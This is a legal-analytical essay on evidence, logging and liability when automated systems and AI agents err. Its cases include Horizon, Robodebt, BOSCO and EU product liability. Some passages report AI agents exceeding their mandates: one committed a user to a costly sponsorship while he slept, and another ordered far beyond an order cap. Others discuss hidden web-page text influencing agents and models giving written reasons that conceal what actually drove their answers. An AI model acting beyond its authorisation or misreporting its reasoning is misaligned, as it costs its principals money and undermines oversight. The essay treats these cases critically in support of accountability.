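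Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that sub-postmasters generally lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to locate a fault. Misra had a computer expert, but he never got the records of known errors he had asked for. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, the evidence that would rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

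Horizon's records had another defect. In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which built the system, could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. A transaction in the branch's records was therefore weak evidence that anyone in the branch had made it.

How far the presumption caused the convictions is disputed. The Ministry of Justice press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* emphasises failures to question and disclose the evidence. That explanation is compatible with blaming the presumption, because the Post Office could assume that Horizon worked while it or Fujitsu held the material that might have rebutted the assumption. Section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction, because someone at Fujitsu could have certified in good faith that the computer was working. A right to see the error records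 would probably have helped her more than a different burden of proof.

### Reform since Horizon

In early 2025 the ministry asked for views on a proposal to limit any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts. The change would not cover what a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The breathalyser is an odd example, since its software calculates the reading. An AI agent's log would contain both kinds of evidence, because it includes the user's messages as well as the agent's output. In its response, PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argued that the presumption does not suit learned systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and proposed tiers of scrutiny instead.

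An amendment of February 2026 would have brought section 69 back (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, proposed a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, opposed it and estimated that 90 per cent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). She argued that without the presumption, defence lawyers would make the prosecution prove the reliability of every device, and that in a rape case that depended on social media messages, the police might need a statement from a foreign company that they cannot compel to give one.

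This is a serious objection to abolishing the presumption generally. It is weaker against Chakrabarti's narrower version, which would still have admitted unchallenged evidence, though Levitt clearly expected defence lawyers to challenge a great deal. Levitt offered instead that the Lord Chancellor would invite the independent committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to draft rules on safeguards and enhanced disclosure for cases that computer-generated evidence could decide. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the presumption stayed.

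Enhanced disclosure would address what went wrong for Misra if the committee defines it to include error records and remote access. Supporters of the amendment cited a letter in which Levitt had written that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests and that India has a strict authentication procedure. Levitt told the House that these comparisons needed more work.

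American federal courts ask the party offering a machine's output to show that the process behind it produces accurate results, often through a written certification. A proposed Rule 707 would also have applied the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) did not recommend the rule, and the committee will study the subject further.

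### A formula withheld in Idaho

Public law has gone further than the law of evidence in making authorities explain their programs. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, people asked how the state had calculated them, and it replied that the formula was a trade secret.

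In the case that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court held that this breached due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. A person can't contest a budget without knowing what produced it. Once the formula could be inspected, it also emerged that the state had built it from past spending records and had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that using it to cut budgets also breached due process.

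A log of inputs and outputs would not have exposed this, because the fault lay in how the state had derived the formula, which an individual file does not record. Each person's assessment could have been entered correctly, and the computer could have applied the formula exactly.

### BOSCO and access to source code

Spain's Supreme Court extended access beyond the formula to the source code. The case concerned BOSCO, software that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit, had found that the program was refusing people who seemed to be entitled to the discount, and asked for its source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court recognised Civio's right of access. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, treats the judgment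 as part of a wider move from publishing documents to making decisions understandable.

France lets people ask for the source code behind an individual decision, and its courts do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse when the person's rights are at stake. Italian courts have treated algorithms as administrative documents. Chinese law formally imposes a comparable duty, but Ferrari Zumbini reports no case in which a citizen has obtained such information through a court.

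Civio didn't have to be a refused applicant, whereas the Idaho claimants were contesting their own budgets. Letting watchdogs inspect the program is sensible, because a pensioner who loses a few euros a month is unlikely to hire a programmer, and one audit can benefit everybody the program has refused. But the current source code doesn't prove which version ran on the day of a particular refusal, so an applicant also needs the log. For a learned model, Ferrari Zumbini warns that handing over everything may overwhelm people with technical material they can't use. A language model's code does little to explain why it refused one applicant, since its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training.

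### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

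Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the authority or firm that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

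These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026.

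Most examples in this field would still fall outside the duties. An agent that buys bearings or books hotels is not normally high-risk, and a rule-based system like the one that fined the baker is generally not AI under the Act.

Even where the duties apply, they mainly serve safety monitoring. Article 12 does not require a record of who approved the system or under what power. Regulators can demand the logs, but the Act gives the affected person only a right, in many cases, to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a dispute. HMRC's notice to Marano dated from 2013, and the courts were still considering it in 2024. A dealer in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a manufacturer that deletes its agent's log after six months may lack the evidence to defend itself.

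### What an AI agent's log must contain

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. One example is a newspaper report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

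For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose without consulting him. We can't tell from Heyneman's request and the final agreement alone. The log would also need the messages in between, including anything the agent asked him and his replies.

The bearings order leads to a longer list. The manufacturer had capped orders at 5,000 bearings, but its agent ordered 40,000. The manufacturer blames the company behind the ordering app, the app company blames the model, and the dealer wants to be paid.

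They need the mandate in force at that moment, because somebody may have raised the cap or cancelled the agent's power the day before. They need the exact versions of the model and the app, since a fault that arrived with an update suggests a different party is at fault than one that had been there all year. The recorded instructions must include the text the app company adds to the manufacturer's request, which the factory's staff may never have seen.

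The log also needs a copy of the data the agent saw, because hidden text on a web page may be gone an hour later. It should record both the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software, and its messages to people, because the two can differ. It should also record human approvals and corrections, as well as remote access by support staff, which sub-postmasters could not see in Horizon, and give the time of every step.

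In the filled-in entry below, the agent needed 4,000 bearings, but the dealer's catalogue sold them in packs of ten.

| Field | Entry 2,208 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:31:07 UTC |
| Mandate in force | No. 17, signed by the purchasing manager on 1 September; at most 5,000 bearings per order; valid to 31 December; register checked at 09:31:05, not cancelled |
| Model and software | Model release of 20 August; ordering app 3.4, installed 12 October |
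| Instructions | Manufacturer: "Keep at least two weeks' stock." App company's standing text no. 52, stored in full |
| Data seen | Stock 1,900; weekly use 1,000; copy of the dealer's catalogue page: "pack of 10, 8.00 euros" |
| Tool calls | Limit check: quantity 4,000, passed. Place order: quantity 4,000, unit "pack", total 32,000 euros |
| Output | Message to dealer: "Please deliver 4,000 as usual." |
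| Human interventions | None on this order |
| Link to entry 2,207 | Hash of that entry |

The mandate's cap was in bearings, but the limit check compared it with a number of packs. This version of the app was two days old. If the previous version had converted packs into bearings, the manufacturer has a good case against the app company. The dealer has a problem too, because the message "4,000 as usual" came with an order for ten times the usual number. If the logs had kept only the request and the final order, the manufacturer, the app company and the dealer would have had to guess what went wrong.

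The app company probably stores this log and may end up in a dispute with the manufacturer. A careful manufacturer would therefore insist on a contract that gives it a copy every day. The dealer's server will have its own record of the order, and two matching logs kept by parties with opposite interests are much stronger evidence than either one alone.

### Making a log hard to alter

A company that keeps its own log could secretly edit it after a dispute begins. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows.

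A simplified version shows the effect. Starting from zero, the system calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the quantity ordered, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Quantity | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4,120 | 0 × 3 + 4,120 = 4,120 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 3,975 | 20 × 3 + 3,975 = 4,035 | 35 |
| Wednesday | 4,060 | 35 × 3 + 4,060 = 4,165 | 65 |

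If somebody later changes Monday's order to 4,150, the fingerprints become 50 for Monday, 25 for Tuesday and 35 for Wednesday, which no longer match the stored ones. This toy method can easily miss changes that leave the last two digits the same, such as 4,120 to 4,220. Real hash functions produce fingerprints so long that, in practice, nobody can find a second text with the same one.

The company could still rewrite Monday's entry and recalculate the whole chain. To make this detectable, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. If the service holds a signed 65 from Wednesday evening, and the company's chain for that evening now ends in 35, the mismatch shows that the company changed the log. The service receives only the fingerprint, so it learns nothing about the orders. In the EU, a timestamp from a qualified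 provider carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate and the data are intact.

The company can still rewrite anything it recorded since the last timestamp, so with daily timestamps it could have until the evening to alter the morning's orders. Hourly timestamps cost little more. The larger gap is that a hash chain protects entries only after someone writes them and doesn't make them true. If Horizon had used a perfect hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false shortfalls. A chain also can't reveal an event that the system never recorded, which is why the other side's log matters.

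### A model's own account of its reasons

Asking the agent why it ordered 40,000 bearings is no substitute for keeping logs. Its answer will probably sound sensible, but the model writes it afterwards from the question and whatever record it still has, and has no access to the calculations that produced the order.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning written before the act is somewhat better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it existed at the time. But Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint they had planted, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per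 cent of the time. Newer models may report what influenced their answers more fully, but a court could not tell that from the text.

People also give reasons that are not their real ones. When officials do this, courts deal with it partly by asking whether the stated reasons legally justify the decision, whatever the official was actually thinking. Courts can apply the same test to a model's stated reasons. But those reasons are poor evidence of what caused the decision, which the manufacturer needs to know to determine whether the app, the model or a hidden instruction was at fault.

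An experiment is better evidence of cause. An expert can run the same model version on the same logged data 50 times, and then 50 times with the suspicious text removed. If the agent buys the unwanted warranty in 46 of the first runs and in none of the second, the text almost certainly caused the purchase. The test works only if the log contains the data and the provider still has the old version. A provider that retires its models after a year could agree to keep them available for such tests.

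### Logs and privacy

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also records a lot about the people involved. The traveller's log would contain his dates, his card payments and perhaps a message explaining that he is going to Lisbon for medical treatment. Heyneman's would include the correspondence of people in Davos who never agreed to deal with a machine that records everything. In a firm, a manager could use the agent's log to check how long each buyer takes to answer.

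EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than they need it. People can often demand deletion, but an organisation may keep what it needs for legal claims. This exception is useful but easy to abuse, because almost any record might be relevant to some future claim. Organisations would do better to set different retention periods for different fields. A booking company could keep the mandate, the versions and the order for as long as someone can sue, and delete the conversation a few months after the trip unless the traveller has complained.

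Deleting an entry would normally break the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the conversation separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the company can delete the conversation without breaking the chain. But if the deleted text was short, such as a single diagnosis, anyone could hash a list of common illnesses and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and destroying that number along with the text.

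## Who answers for the harm when an automated act is wrong

The tax office's log shows that its computer read the wrong filing date, so the office will set aside the baker's 250-euro fine. But she has paid her accountant 180 euros to contest it, and German tax procedure does not normally refund the cost of a successful objection. She can recover the money only by claiming damages from the state, and a wrong fine alone does not entitle her to damages.

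### Annulment, compensation and personal accountability

To annul an act, or set it aside, a court normally has to find only that the act was unlawful. The court annuls the baker's fine because the date was wrong, regardless of whether the scanning contractor was careless or a smudged postmark would have misled anyone.

Compensation is harder to get. In Germany and Austria, the state's duty to compensate for harm caused by unlawful official action (state liability) generally depends on fault. The claimant has to show that somebody exercising public power intentionally or carelessly broke an official duty, and that this caused the loss. If the contractor had tested its scanner properly and a smudge still caused the error, the baker would avoid the fine but not recover the 180 euros.

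A person can be held accountable only if they can be identified, did something wrong, and can still be disciplined, prosecuted or sued. German and Austrian officials rarely pay victims themselves. The state pays, and it can reclaim the money only from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This protects clerks from financial ruin over ordinary mistakes, but a victim can receive full compensation while no official faces any consequence.

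People can sometimes get compensation even when a court would not annul the decision. Suppose a town's chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she cannot claim housing benefit yet, and she applies two months late. The town then grants the benefit from the month of her application, as the law requires. No court will annul that decision, because it is lawful, but she may have a claim for the two lost months. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK (2026), saw this kind of risk in an earlier draft of Austria's new law, which proposed chatbots that guide people through an entire application. It warned that authorities would take on a new responsibility, including liability in damages.

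A person who misses the deadline for challenging a decision can also lose the right to compensation. Austrian law generally bars compensation for a loss the person could have prevented by a legal challenge, and German law bars it for people who carelessly failed to bring one. Someone who misses the two-week deadline for objecting to a fully automated Austrian decision may therefore be unable to overturn the decision or recover the loss.

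### Fault when no official acted

ÖRAK questioned how courts could examine fault, because no official approves a decision under section 18a and the draft attributed the decision only to "the authority". ÖRAK wanted a human being to have final responsibility.

This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to compensation. Under Austria's state liability act, claimants do not have to name the official. They need to prove only that the loss could not have arisen unless some official of the body they are suing broke the law. Section 18a also creates duties that officials can breach. If nobody documented a test or sampled the results, the claimant can point to that.

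The more carefully an authority follows section 18a, the less likely people are to be compensated for the errors that remain. Suppose an authority does everything the section requires. Its model passes a thorough test and officials check samples every week, but the model still rejects one grant application by citing a document that does not exist. An official who invented a document would plainly be at fault, but here there may be no one to blame. The applicant can get the refusal annulled but may have to bear the losses from the delay herself.

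ÖRAK's objection is much stronger as an argument about personal accountability, because attributing a decision to an authority does not identify anyone who could be disciplined.

One solution is to look for fault earlier, in the design or supervision of the system. Ștefan (2026), in *Administrative Responsibility for the use of AI in Public Administration*, discusses whether a programming error counts as administrative fault and whether deploying an untested or unsupervised system is negligent. In her view, fault can include a lack of human oversight and a failure to give reasons, as with the risk scores that tax offices use. She also draws on the French idea of *faute de service*, a failure of the public service as an institution, regardless of which employee made the mistake.

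Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, takes a similar approach, according to De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*. A claimant has to prove either a significant error in programming the algorithm or a serious failure to check afterwards that it was working. This suits a rule-based system, where an error can be traced to a wrongly written rule. A learned model may have no wrong line of code, so the claim depends almost entirely on whether the checks were good enough, and the authority holds the evidence.

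### Traffic lights that fail

German courts faced a version of this problem long before AI. In July 1963, a driver entered a junction in Nuremberg on a green light and collided with a car from the right. The light on the right-hand side of the other driver's street was dark, and a building site hid the second light, on the left. The claimant recovered nothing from the other driver's side, so he sued the city for 999 marks.

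He lost at every level. In *Versagen einer Verkehrssignalanlage* (1970), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) held that the officials were not at fault. The lights had met the latest technical standards when the city installed them, and the officials could reasonably think that one visible light was enough for a street with two open lanes. The court also refused to make the city liable without fault. The legislature had introduced such liability only for particular risks, and the judges thought courts would need many years to settle its limits. They mentioned that it might extend to cases where vandals remove road signs.

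Finally, the driver argued that the city had encroached on his property, for which German law can require compensation even without fault. The court replied that the encroachment must be direct, and that the city had at most created a danger that led to damage when combined with other circumstances.

A traffic light that shows green to both sides, which German lawyers call "hostile green", is worse than a dark one because it signals to each driver that he may go. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice applied a North Rhine-Westphalia statute to such a case. The statute requires public-order authorities to pay compensation for unlawful measures whether or not anyone was at fault. The two rulings are compatible because a dark light is not an order, while a wrong green light is itself an unlawful official act. An automated fine resembles the green light. But the 1986 claimant benefited from one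 German state's statute, and the baker would need a similar rule for taxes.

### Liability without fault

The main argument for liability without fault is equal treatment. If a police officer carelessly waves two streams of traffic into each other, the state pays. If the state replaces the officer with a traffic light that makes the same mistake, it seems unfair for the victims to lose their claim because a machine cannot be careless. The authority also saves money on every case it automates, so it can spread the cost of the few that go wrong.

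The German federal parliament accepted this reasoning in a state liability act of 1981. The act treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if the device exercised public power in place of people and the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the act down in 1982 because the federation had no power to pass it. A constitutional amendment gave the federation that power in 1994, but no comparable act followed.

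The comparison with a person is a sensible limit, because otherwise an applicant might be better off when a machine makes a debatable mistake than when an official makes the same one. Under the 1981 test, an applicant would be compensated if the machine invented a document, but not if it made an arguable decision about whether a divorce excuses late tax returns.

Slovakia's 2003 state liability act does not require fault for unlawful decisions or incorrect official procedure, though a claimant must normally get an unlawful decision set aside first. *Automated Decision-Making in Administrative Penal Matters* (Lengyel, 2025) analyses how the act applies to penalties that AI gets wrong.

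A compromise is to presume fault and let the authority disprove it. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Wassereinbruch durch Bruch einer gemeindlichen Wasserleitung* (1971), a timber merchant sued over flooding from a burst town water pipe. The judges again rejected general liability without fault, but they allowed a claim under an old rule on buildings and similar structures, which presumes that the owner was careless. For automated decisions, such a rule would make the authority produce its tests and samples. This seems the least the law should do, since the applicant can't see them. She would still get no compensation if the authority's records showed that it had taken proper care.

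### What the eleven legal systems would award

The comparison of ten countries and the European Union included a case on damages. An AI program for predicting crime flags a heavily tattooed football fan as a potential hooligan. After somebody accuses him of assaulting a rival supporter, he is immediately banned from sports events and wants compensation.

De Bellis finds that the national experts mostly agreed that the fan could get the ban annulled, but disagreed much more about compensation. They gave different reasons for annulment. The EU's AI Act prohibits predictions of this kind, German law would require objective facts showing a threat, and American courts would require a hearing.

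In the Netherlands, the experts assumed that a discriminatory ban was unlawful and attributable to the authority, so the fan would have to show a concrete loss sufficiently connected with the ban. In Italy he would also need to prove the programming error or the failure to check. In Austria his claim might fail if an officer had issued the ban after the machine's warning, because it would be difficult to prove that the warning caused the loss. Many legal systems require human review as a safeguard, but it can make compensation harder to get.

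German and Austrian law would compensate only financial loss, which for this fan means little more than the price of the tickets he could not use. Italy also allows claims for non-financial harm, because it can treat the case as improper processing of personal data. An American court could award damages for distress and ostracism, and perhaps punitive damages. In China he could receive a consolation payment if he proved psychological harm, along with an official apology to restore his reputation.

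The difference between these rules may be small for a fine, but it is large when the main harm is fear, shame or illness, as it was for many Australians who received Robodebt notices.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to claim back welfare payments. A program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year, and compared the fortnightly figure with what the person had reported.

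Suppose a student earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. The program averaged her yearly income of 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, which came to 1,000 each. She had correctly reported zero while on benefits, but the program treated 13,000 dollars as concealed income. If she could not explain the difference, perhaps because an old employer had closed, she owed a debt. As with the Horizon shortfalls in Britain, the person had to disprove the computer's figure.

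The program worked as its designers intended, but the rule was unlawful because the law based welfare payments on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from about 381,000 of them. It recovered the money by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and withdrawing money from bank accounts.

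A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each annulment helped only the person who had appealed, and the program kept producing new debts. The scheme ended only after the government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that it had no proper basis for her debt.

### Two settlements and a Royal Commission

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, began the same month. It first sought the return of the money and damages for negligence, and later also alleged that the government had known it was acting unlawfully. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million. According to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), he was not convinced that the government had known from the start, and preferred "a stuff-up" to "a conspiracy" as the explanation. The $1.2 billion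 in the headline also includes refunds and cancelled debts.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, published its report in July 2023. The inquiry brought to light thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

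Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, then tried to reopen the settlement in September 2024. They relied on misfeasance in public office, which requires a claimant to prove that a public officer acted beyond their powers while purporting to do their job, and that this caused damage. The officer must also have known that the conduct was unlawful and likely to harm the claimant, or have been recklessly indifferent to both.

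This is much harder to prove than carelessness, but automation added little difficulty because the claim concerned what five senior officials knew while designing and running the scheme. Beach thought it would not have been difficult to hold the Commonwealth, the federal government, liable for their conduct, either as their employer or by attributing the conduct to it directly under the rules of agency. No court had to decide this, because the parties agreed a new settlement in 2025.

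Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth will pay up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the first 112 million. Of this, 475 million is compensation, up to 13.5 million is for legal costs and up to 60 million is for administering the scheme. The broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

People from whom the government recovered money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed 1,750 dollars without further evidence. Those who owed an averaged debt but paid nothing towards it can get 1,000 dollars if they show that it harmed them. Claimants with larger losses can choose an individual assessment, which allows up to 20,000 dollars for certain non-financial harm and up to 50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Relatives who became ill after a death to which Robodebt materially contributed can also claim. But people whose debts were based on income details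 they supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter get nothing.

The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October. The remaining dispute is over the fee of the company that financed the challenge. Beach allowed the company 35 million dollars, about half of the 71 million it wanted, and Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company is contesting the cut.

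### Who bore personal consequences

The money comes from the Commonwealth, so taxpayers bear the cost of what the officials did. The officials themselves faced two main inquiries.

The Australian Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed the department that ran the scheme. Among other things, Campbell had failed to ensure that her department sought legal advice in 2017, and she had caused averaging to resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Neither could be punished because both had left, but for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when applying for public service work.

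Only four of the 12 still worked for the public service. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of the four retired before a sanction could apply. The commission publicly named only the two former heads. The code does not apply to ministers.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced in March 2026 that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*). Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names them as Mark Withnell, who misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, who misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

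The victims received much more compensation than the first settlement had offered, while most officials received only adverse findings. Investigators knew who had designed the scheme and what most of them had written, so the computer was not the reason these officials avoided further penalties. Officials could be disciplined only while they stayed in their jobs, and answers that an inquiry forces people to give often can't be used to convict them.

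### Finland's officials

Finland considered accountability before it allowed general automation of government decisions. Section 118 of its constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions and lets people harmed by an unlawful act demand punishment and damages. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration because its automated decisions did not fit this system. Somebody was formally in charge, but it was hard to tell which official was responsible for a particular assessment.

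Rules in force since May 2023 address this by attaching responsibility to the preparation of the system. Authorities may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which in practice excludes learned models from making the decision. Before the program starts, the authority must document the process, arrange quality control and formally decide to put the program into use, so that the officials who carried out each step can be identified. The recipient can normally have a human review the result free of charge.

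This answers ÖRAK's objection better than section 18a does. An official who approves an unlawful rule has performed an official act of her own and can be disciplined or prosecuted for it. If Australia had had such a system in 2015, somebody would have had to approve averaging as lawful before the first letter went out. A dishonest official might have approved it anyway, but the signature would have made it hard to blame colleagues later.

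Under this system, officials may refuse to sign even good rules if they fear prosecution, and responsibility can be divided among so many people that each made only a small, excusable mistake. The system also doesn't guarantee compensation, since an official can approve a sound rule that fails because of a bad scan. It depends heavily on excluding learned models, because an official can reasonably answer for a rule she has read, but much less so for a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

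### A flat without heating

When an AI agent outside government causes harm, there is no administrative act to annul and no public service code for the software's makers, so the dispute is mostly about money.

Suppose a company that rents out flats uses an AI agent to save energy. One January, the agent mistakes an occupied flat for an empty one and turns off the heating while the tenant is away. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins furniture worth 6,000 euros. The landlord bought the agent from an app company, which built it on a developer's model. The tenant is not a party to the contracts between these companies.

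| Route | What the tenant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm she sues owed her a duty of care and was careless, and this caused her loss |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The agent did something that would have been a wrong if an employee had done it, in the course of the landlord's business |
| EU product liability | The product was defective, she suffered a type of damage that the directive covers, and the defect caused it |
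| The withdrawn EU proposal | The firm was at fault, the fault probably influenced the AI's output, and the output caused the damage |
| California's AB 316 | Whatever her underlying claim requires |

In a negligence claim, the tenant could argue that the landlord should have set a minimum temperature that the agent could not override. This is a strong argument because such a limit is easy to set. To make a claim against the app company or the developer, she would need to know how the agent misread the flat, which is difficult without the logs. PYMNTS reports Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that care that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards have settled.

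A negligence claim is less useful to the traveller whose agent paid 340 euros for a flight instead of 200. Many legal systems do not normally let people recover purely financial loss through negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. Moffatt could rely on such a relationship because he was the airline's customer and had asked its chatbot for information.

### The agent as an employee

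If a caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating, the landlord would generally have to pay even if it had chosen and trained him well. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie note that these rules on employers and principals point towards making companies responsible for their AI agents. The analogy helps the tenant a great deal, since she would no longer have to find out what the landlord did wrong.

The main objection to treating the agent like an employee is that an employer is liable only if the employee commits a wrong, and software owes nobody a duty and cannot commit one. A court could instead compare the agent's conduct with what a competent caretaker would do, as Germany's 1981 act compared the device with an official. The comparison works for turning off heating in an occupied flat. It works less well for tasks no person does, such as adjusting 10,000 radiators every minute, and it is too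 lenient where software should do better than any caretaker.

The analogy also gives less protection in Germany, where an employer can escape this form of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A landlord could similarly argue that it had chosen a well-tested agent, and the tenant would again have to argue about fault.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive. A person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The app company would normally be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component.

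A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, this assessment takes into account the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by a failure to supply the updates needed to keep the product safe.

The directive eases the tenant's burden of proof. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows they are likely. The company may rebut these presumptions. These rules would have helped in a case like the sub-postmasters', where the other side held the error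 records.

The directive's weakness is that it compensates individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It covers the tenant's furniture but not the traveller's extra 140 euros, the manufacturer's unwanted ball bearings or the fee for the baker's accountant. For agents whose usual mistake is overspending, the directive will therefore matter much less than its treatment of AI suggests.

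### The withdrawn proposal and AB 316

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in September 2022 to help people who had to prove fault in claims about AI. In the heating case, the tenant would still have had to show that, say, the app company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. But if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's output, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the company proved otherwise. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems.

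The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to the tenant, because the product liability rules contain similar aids. It matters more for people with purely financial losses, whose claims still fall under national fault law and who may have to prove how somebody's carelessness led a learned model to produce a bad result.

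California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Baker McKenzie points out that the law keeps other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The app company could still show that the landlord had disabled a warning, or that the pipe would have frozen anyway.

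AB 316 would not have helped the tenant prove anything. It stops the three companies from blaming the agent, as Air Canada in effect did with its chatbot, but each can still blame the other two. It also creates no liability where nobody was careless and the product was not defective. Its main value is probably that it removes an argument that might have appealed to juries.

American claimants can also sue over a defective design, missing safeguards or a failure to warn users. Florida's attorney general has used this theory against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS.

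### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Liability law decides whom the tenant can sue, but the defendant may not end up bearing the loss. Suppose she recovers her 6,000 euros from the landlord. The landlord's contract with the app company limits the company's liability to one year's fees, here 2,400 euros. The landlord can pass on at most that amount, so the landlord or its insurer bears at least 3,600 euros.

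An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can send the loss back the other way. If the landlord promised to indemnify the app company against claims from tenants, and the tenant sued the app company successfully, the landlord would have to reimburse the company. The developer may have a similar clause in its contract with the app company. In such a chain, the loss tends to fall on the party with the least bargaining power, which may not be the one that could have prevented it.

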